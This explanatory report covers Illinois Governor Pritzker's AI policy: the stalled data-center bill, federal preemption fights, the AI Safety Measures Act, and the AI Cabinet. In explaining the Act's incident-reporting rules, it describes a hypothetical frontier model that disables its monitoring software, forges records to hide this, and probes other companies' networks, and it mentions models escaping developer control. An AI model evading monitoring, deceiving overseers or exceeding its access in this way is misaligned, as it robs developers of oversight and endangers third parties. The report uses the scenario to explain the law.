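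The negotiations broke down. Villivalam had also sponsored a narrower proposal, which environmental advocates called a "skinny" data-center bill, according to *Data center inaction* (Doughterty, 2026). Neither proposal became law by the end of the session.

Miller (2026), in *Bears get stadium bill, data centers avoid regulation*, attributed the failure to regulate data centers to the split between unions and environmental groups. Energy bills in Illinois generally need both groups' consent. Unions provide money and campaign workers to Democrats, while environmental groups had public opinion on their side. Even after talks through Thanksgiving week, the two sides sometimes seemed farther from agreement than ever.

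In the same session, large majorities in both chambers passed a bill to help the Chicago Bears build a stadium in Illinois. Pritzker's staff had spent long hours negotiating over the team's future. The comparison is unflattering to Pritzker, although the Bears had endorsed the stadium bill, and unions and environmentalists had not agreed on a text for the data-center bill.

In early December, Pritzker's suspension of new incentives was still in force and no data-center law had replaced it, though talks were due to continue. *Negotiations Over Illinois Data Center Regulations Stall* (Gopal, 2026) reported that the January session, before the newly elected legislature takes office, was the last chance to pass the POWER Act without reintroducing it.

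## What is his position on AI risk, and who does he think should regulate it?

Like President Trump, Pritzker wants the federal government to regulate AI, but he wants much stricter rules than Trump does. On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that conflict with his national policy. In July 2026, Pritzker signed a state law on the most advanced AI models without waiting for Congress.

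### The federal order

The order directed Attorney General Pam Bondi to create an AI Litigation Task Force, which would sue states over their AI laws. States that did not comply could also lose federal money, such as grants for high-speed internet, according to AGORA's *Executive Order on Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. At the signing, Trump said companies should be able to get approvals from one source instead of going to several states. He called Pritzker "a totally unreasonable person," The Center Square reported.

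A spokesperson for Pritzker called the order "unlawful" and "a blatant federal overreach," according to Illinois Public Media.

The administration wants federal preemption, in which federal law displaces state law on the same subject. It mainly argues that state-by-state regulation creates "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes," a phrase Bondi quoted in *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), the Justice Department memo that set up the task force. She added that this is especially hard on start-ups. Small companies may struggle to follow the law in every state, which large companies can afford to do.

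An executive order directs federal agencies but cannot void a state law by itself. Preemption normally requires an act of Congress. According to JD Supra's *Inside the DOJ’s New AI Litigation Task Force*, the Commerce Department must first refer a state law to the task force, then the Justice Department must sue, and a court must block the law. Companies have to obey the law until then.

David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, suggested that the federal government could override state AI laws because it has the power to regulate interstate commerce. John Bergmayer, a lawyer at the advocacy group Public Knowledge, replied that states regulate such commerce all the time. Capitol Fax's *Illinois legislator vows that state won't be bullied by Trump executive order* (2025) reports that he cited a 2023 Supreme Court decision upholding California's rules on pork even though they affected farmers elsewhere.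 Bergmayer's argument seems stronger because the power Sacks described belongs to Congress, not the president. A court could still strike down a state law on constitutional grounds.

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens." States would keep general laws, such as those on fraud and child safety, but they "should not be permitted to regulate AI development," according to Jenner & Block's *Takeaways from the White House’s Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. The proposal would therefore displace state laws aimed at AI developers.

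The Justice Department does not appear to have sued Illinois over AI. Its December 2025 suit against Pritzker was over a law on immigration officers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Illinois Faces Suit From DOJ Over Immigration Enforcement Law* (2025). Its first known AI target was Colorado, the only state whose AI law Trump's order singled out, as Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) noted. In April 2026, the department joined a lawsuit by the AI company xAI against that law.

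In the Colorado case, the Justice Department objects to making companies prevent unintentional discrimination. Illinois's 2024 law on AI in employment also covers unintentional discrimination. If the argument succeeds against Colorado, the 2024 Illinois law may be easier to challenge than the one Pritzker signed in 2026.

### Who the AI Safety Measures Act covers

Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315, the AI Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. Illinois became the third state with a broad law on frontier AI, after California and New York, and its law uses largely the same definitions and structure as theirs, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

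The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A chip that performs a thousand trillion operations a second would take about 3,200 years to reach that number, and ten thousand of these chips working together would take almost four months.

Some duties apply to every developer of a frontier model, but most apply only to large developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, including affiliated companies. This threshold is based on total revenue, though some news reports incorrectly described it as revenue from a particular model.

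The law is mainly about "catastrophic risk." This is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have done one of these things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
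- escaped the control of its developer or user

The statute sets the property threshold at $1 billion. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, incorrectly gave it as $1 million, and WTTW News' *With New Democratic Congress Incoming, Pritzker Calls for Federal AI Regulations* (2026) repeated the error in November. The mistake may come from the maximum fine for a first violation, which is $1 million.

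Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives 1 January 2027 as the date the law takes effect. Large developers must file disclosure statements by then, and the sections on incidents and whistleblowers should apply from the same date because they set no later one. The requirements for safety frameworks and audits start on 1 January 2028, which Dougherty reported as the effective date of the law.

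| Duty | Who has it | Starts |
|---|---|---|
| File a yearly disclosure statement and help pay the state's costs | Large developers | January 2027 |
| Publish a report with each new model | All frontier developers | January 2027 |
| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | January 2027 |
| Protect safety staff who report dangers | All frontier developers | January 2027 |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Large developers | January 2028 |
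| Hire an independent auditor every year | Large developers | January 2028 |

### How the law works

A safety framework is a document explaining how the company tests for catastrophic risks and what it does about them. It must cover, among other things, how the company decides that a model has become dangerous and how it keeps the model from being stolen. It must also cover models the company uses internally, including the risk that one gets around the company's oversight.

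The company chooses its own tests and safeguards, but it must then follow them, and the state can fine it if it doesn't. If it makes a material change to the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons.

The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident. One is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The other three involve actual harm.

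Suppose a company is using a new frontier model to test its own network. At 9 a.m. on a Monday, engineers find that the model has turned off its monitoring software and forged records to hide this. It has also been looking for ways into other companies' networks. Nobody told it to do any of this, and none of it was part of a test.

The company would probably have to report the incident because the model deceived its developer to avoid monitoring and was preparing for something that could become an unsupervised cyberattack. The company would have until 9 a.m. on Thursday, 72 hours after it learned the facts, to tell the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. It would have to give the date, say why the incident qualified and briefly describe what happened. California allows 15 days for the same kind of report.

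If the model had broken into a hospital's systems and put patients in immediate danger, the company would also have 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. The public might not hear about either report, because the law exempts both from public-records requests. From January 2029, the emergency agency must publish yearly totals without naming companies.

The company would not have to report the same behavior if it appeared in a test designed to provoke it. It also would not have to report the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, unless someone was hurt as a result. This seems like a significant gap, since thieves could use the model to do harm later.

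The state may not learn about an incident unless someone inside the company speaks up. Developers therefore can't punish employees who manage safety risks for reporting a serious danger or a violation of the law to the authorities. Large developers must also give these employees a way to report concerns anonymously within the company, with monthly updates on any investigation.

The yearly third-party audit checks whether a large developer has substantially complied with the law's rules on frameworks and transparency. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

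Illinois is the first state to require these audits every year. Dougherty reported that New York requires a single audit when a developer first becomes large enough to qualify, but Latham & Watkins found no audit requirement there.

A large developer that breaks the rules faces a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can seek these fines, and the law gives injured people no new right to sue. A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, and a much smaller share for the biggest developers, which may worry more about a bad audit.

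The law also stops Illinois cities from regulating frontier models. Lawmakers evidently saw some value in a single set of rules, at least within the state.

### Supporters and objections

The bill came from the legislature. Senator Mary Edly-Allen, who had also sponsored the laws on digital copies of performers, led it in the Senate, and Representative Daniel Didech in the House. The Senate passed it on 21 May 2026 after replacing the entire original text, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Organisational requirement in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)*. The vote was 52–5, according to *Illinois Advances AI Safety Bill With New Oversight Requirements*, and all five opponents were Republicans. The House vote was unanimous.

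OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill. OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told a Senate committee that the federal government was well placed to lead on frontier safety, but that Illinois, California and New York could help create a "de facto national direction of travel." Lawmakers estimated that the three states make up about 40 percent of the U.S. AI market.

The companies also had practical reasons to support it. Developers that already comply with the California and New York laws will need to do little more for Illinois until 2028, according to Latham & Watkins. And if states are going to regulate, similar laws are easier to follow than conflicting ones.

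TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected to the audits. Its representative, Ninia Linero, said private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications. Latham & Watkins expects few qualified auditors at first, because financial auditors often know little about AI safety and AI safety researchers may have no formal audit experience.

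Scott Wisor of Secure AI, an advocacy group that helped shape the bill, thought the audits should go further. He told Dougherty that an auditor checks whether a company follows its own framework, but that a company could follow it and still release a dangerous model. He wanted outsiders to evaluate the risks of the models themselves and judge when each is ready for release.

Satisfying both critics would be hard. An auditor needs fairly little judgment to check a company against its own written promises, which partly answers TechNet's objection, but this check reveals little about whether the model is safe. Wisor's proposal would address that, but it would need the agreed standards that TechNet says don't exist.

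### Pritzker's own words on AI risk

In spring 2026, after meeting technology executives in Silicon Valley, Pritzker told foreign consular officials in Chicago that AI would change daily life within three years. "Everything is going to be turned upside down," he said, according to CBS News' *Gov. JB Pritzker fears about impact of AI on everyday life*. He did not want children to learn "only from AI" and complained that nobody in Washington was advancing a plan.

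When Pritzker signed the AI Safety Measures Act in July, he said Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation." He blamed the delay on politicians "captive to special interests" that profit from a lack of rules. He also said guardrails could "benefit both industry and the public," but he has been more specific about AI's dangers than its benefits.

His warnings grew stronger in September. *Pritzker asks feds to regulate AI amid growing concern; Trump not convinced* (Reed, 2026) reports that he called for federal regulation after a safety researcher resigned from a leading AI company and said that AI development was putting lives at risk. In a television interview on 20 September, Pritzker called AI "dangerous on the level of nuclear weapons" (ABC News, *Gov. Pritzker*, 2026). He said that its developers had not controlled some "breakouts" and that letting them regulate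 themselves was a mistake. Trump, by contrast, had called fears about AI a "hoax" and announced an "AI Force" to speed up the industry's growth.

But Pritzker said of AI development, "We don't need to shut it down entirely." He also opposed Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal to ban superintelligence (AI that would far exceed human abilities). He argued that a ban would not work because AI already exists, not that superintelligence would be safe.

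The law Pritzker signed is mild, given that he compares AI to nuclear weapons. It requires companies to disclose risks and keep their own promises, but they don't need the state's permission to train or release a model. He may see it as a first step, and he said in the same interview that "you can't do this state by state."

### The AI Cabinet

On 22 September, two days after the interview, Pritzker issued an executive order creating the AI Cabinet, an unpaid advisory group that can't make rules. In the press release in Miller (2026), *Gov. Pritzker creates AI Cabinet to assess risks, recommend safeguards*, his office presented it as a response to federal inaction.

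The AI Cabinet will help the state prepare for AI-related incidents and protect public assets such as water systems and schools. It will also look at whether Illinois could use its spending and permits to influence AI companies. For example, the state could require AI safety standards in state contracts or make them a condition of data-center tax incentives. Pritzker suspended new incentives in July, so the tax condition would matter only if the state brought them back.

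The most far-reaching question for the group is whether AI companies should face strict liability, which would make them pay for harm their AI causes even if they were careful. Under strict liability, if an AI model shut down a town's water supply, the town would only have to show that the AI caused the damage. In an ordinary negligence case, it would also have to show that the developer had failed to take reasonable care.

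Supporters of strict liability argue that developers know the most about their models and would take more care if they had to pay for every harm. Critics argue that it could discourage useful products and make developers pay for misuse they could not have prevented. Strict liability would be a much bigger change than the AI Safety Measures Act, which gives victims no new right to sue. Pritzker's office asked the AI Cabinet to assess the idea but did not endorse it.

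The group will combine outside experts with senior officials from eight state agencies, including the emergency management agency and the state police. In September Pritzker's office promised to announce the members "in the coming weeks." It is not clear whether the office has done so.

### What he wants from Congress

On 4 November 2026, the morning after his reelection, Pritzker released about 200 proposals for the new Congress. His office's summary, *Gov. Pritzker Releases “Fighting for Illinois”* (State of Illinois Newsroom, 2026), mentions AI only in a general call to "implement AI guardrails." According to WTTW News, the full plan calls for federal rules on AI risk assessment, testing and monitoring, along with stronger privacy laws and efficiency requirements for data centers.

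Pritzker seems to want the federal government to set minimum rules for AI while leaving existing state laws in place. The November plan proposes that federal action build on what Illinois and other states have done, not override it, although his remark in September that states can't do this one by one might suggest that he wants federal rules to replace state laws. It is less clear whether he thinks states should be free to pass stricter laws in the future.

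The AI Safety Measures Act already allows a developer to follow federal rules instead of the state's if the state finds the federal rules at least roughly as strict, including on audits and incident reports. The developer would then not have to do the same work twice.

Trump's current approach probably would not qualify. In September he announced an accord with the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia. It calls for the companies to monitor their models' capabilities and use independent auditors, but it is not binding.

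Didech, the Illinois law's House sponsor, also said that strong federal regulation would be better than 50 different state laws. Megan Stokes of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, warned that state laws could conflict on frontier models as well as on chatbots and AI in education and therapy. Her concern seems stronger for these narrower laws, since the three state laws on frontier models are so similar.

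Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but any AI bill they pass will need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.
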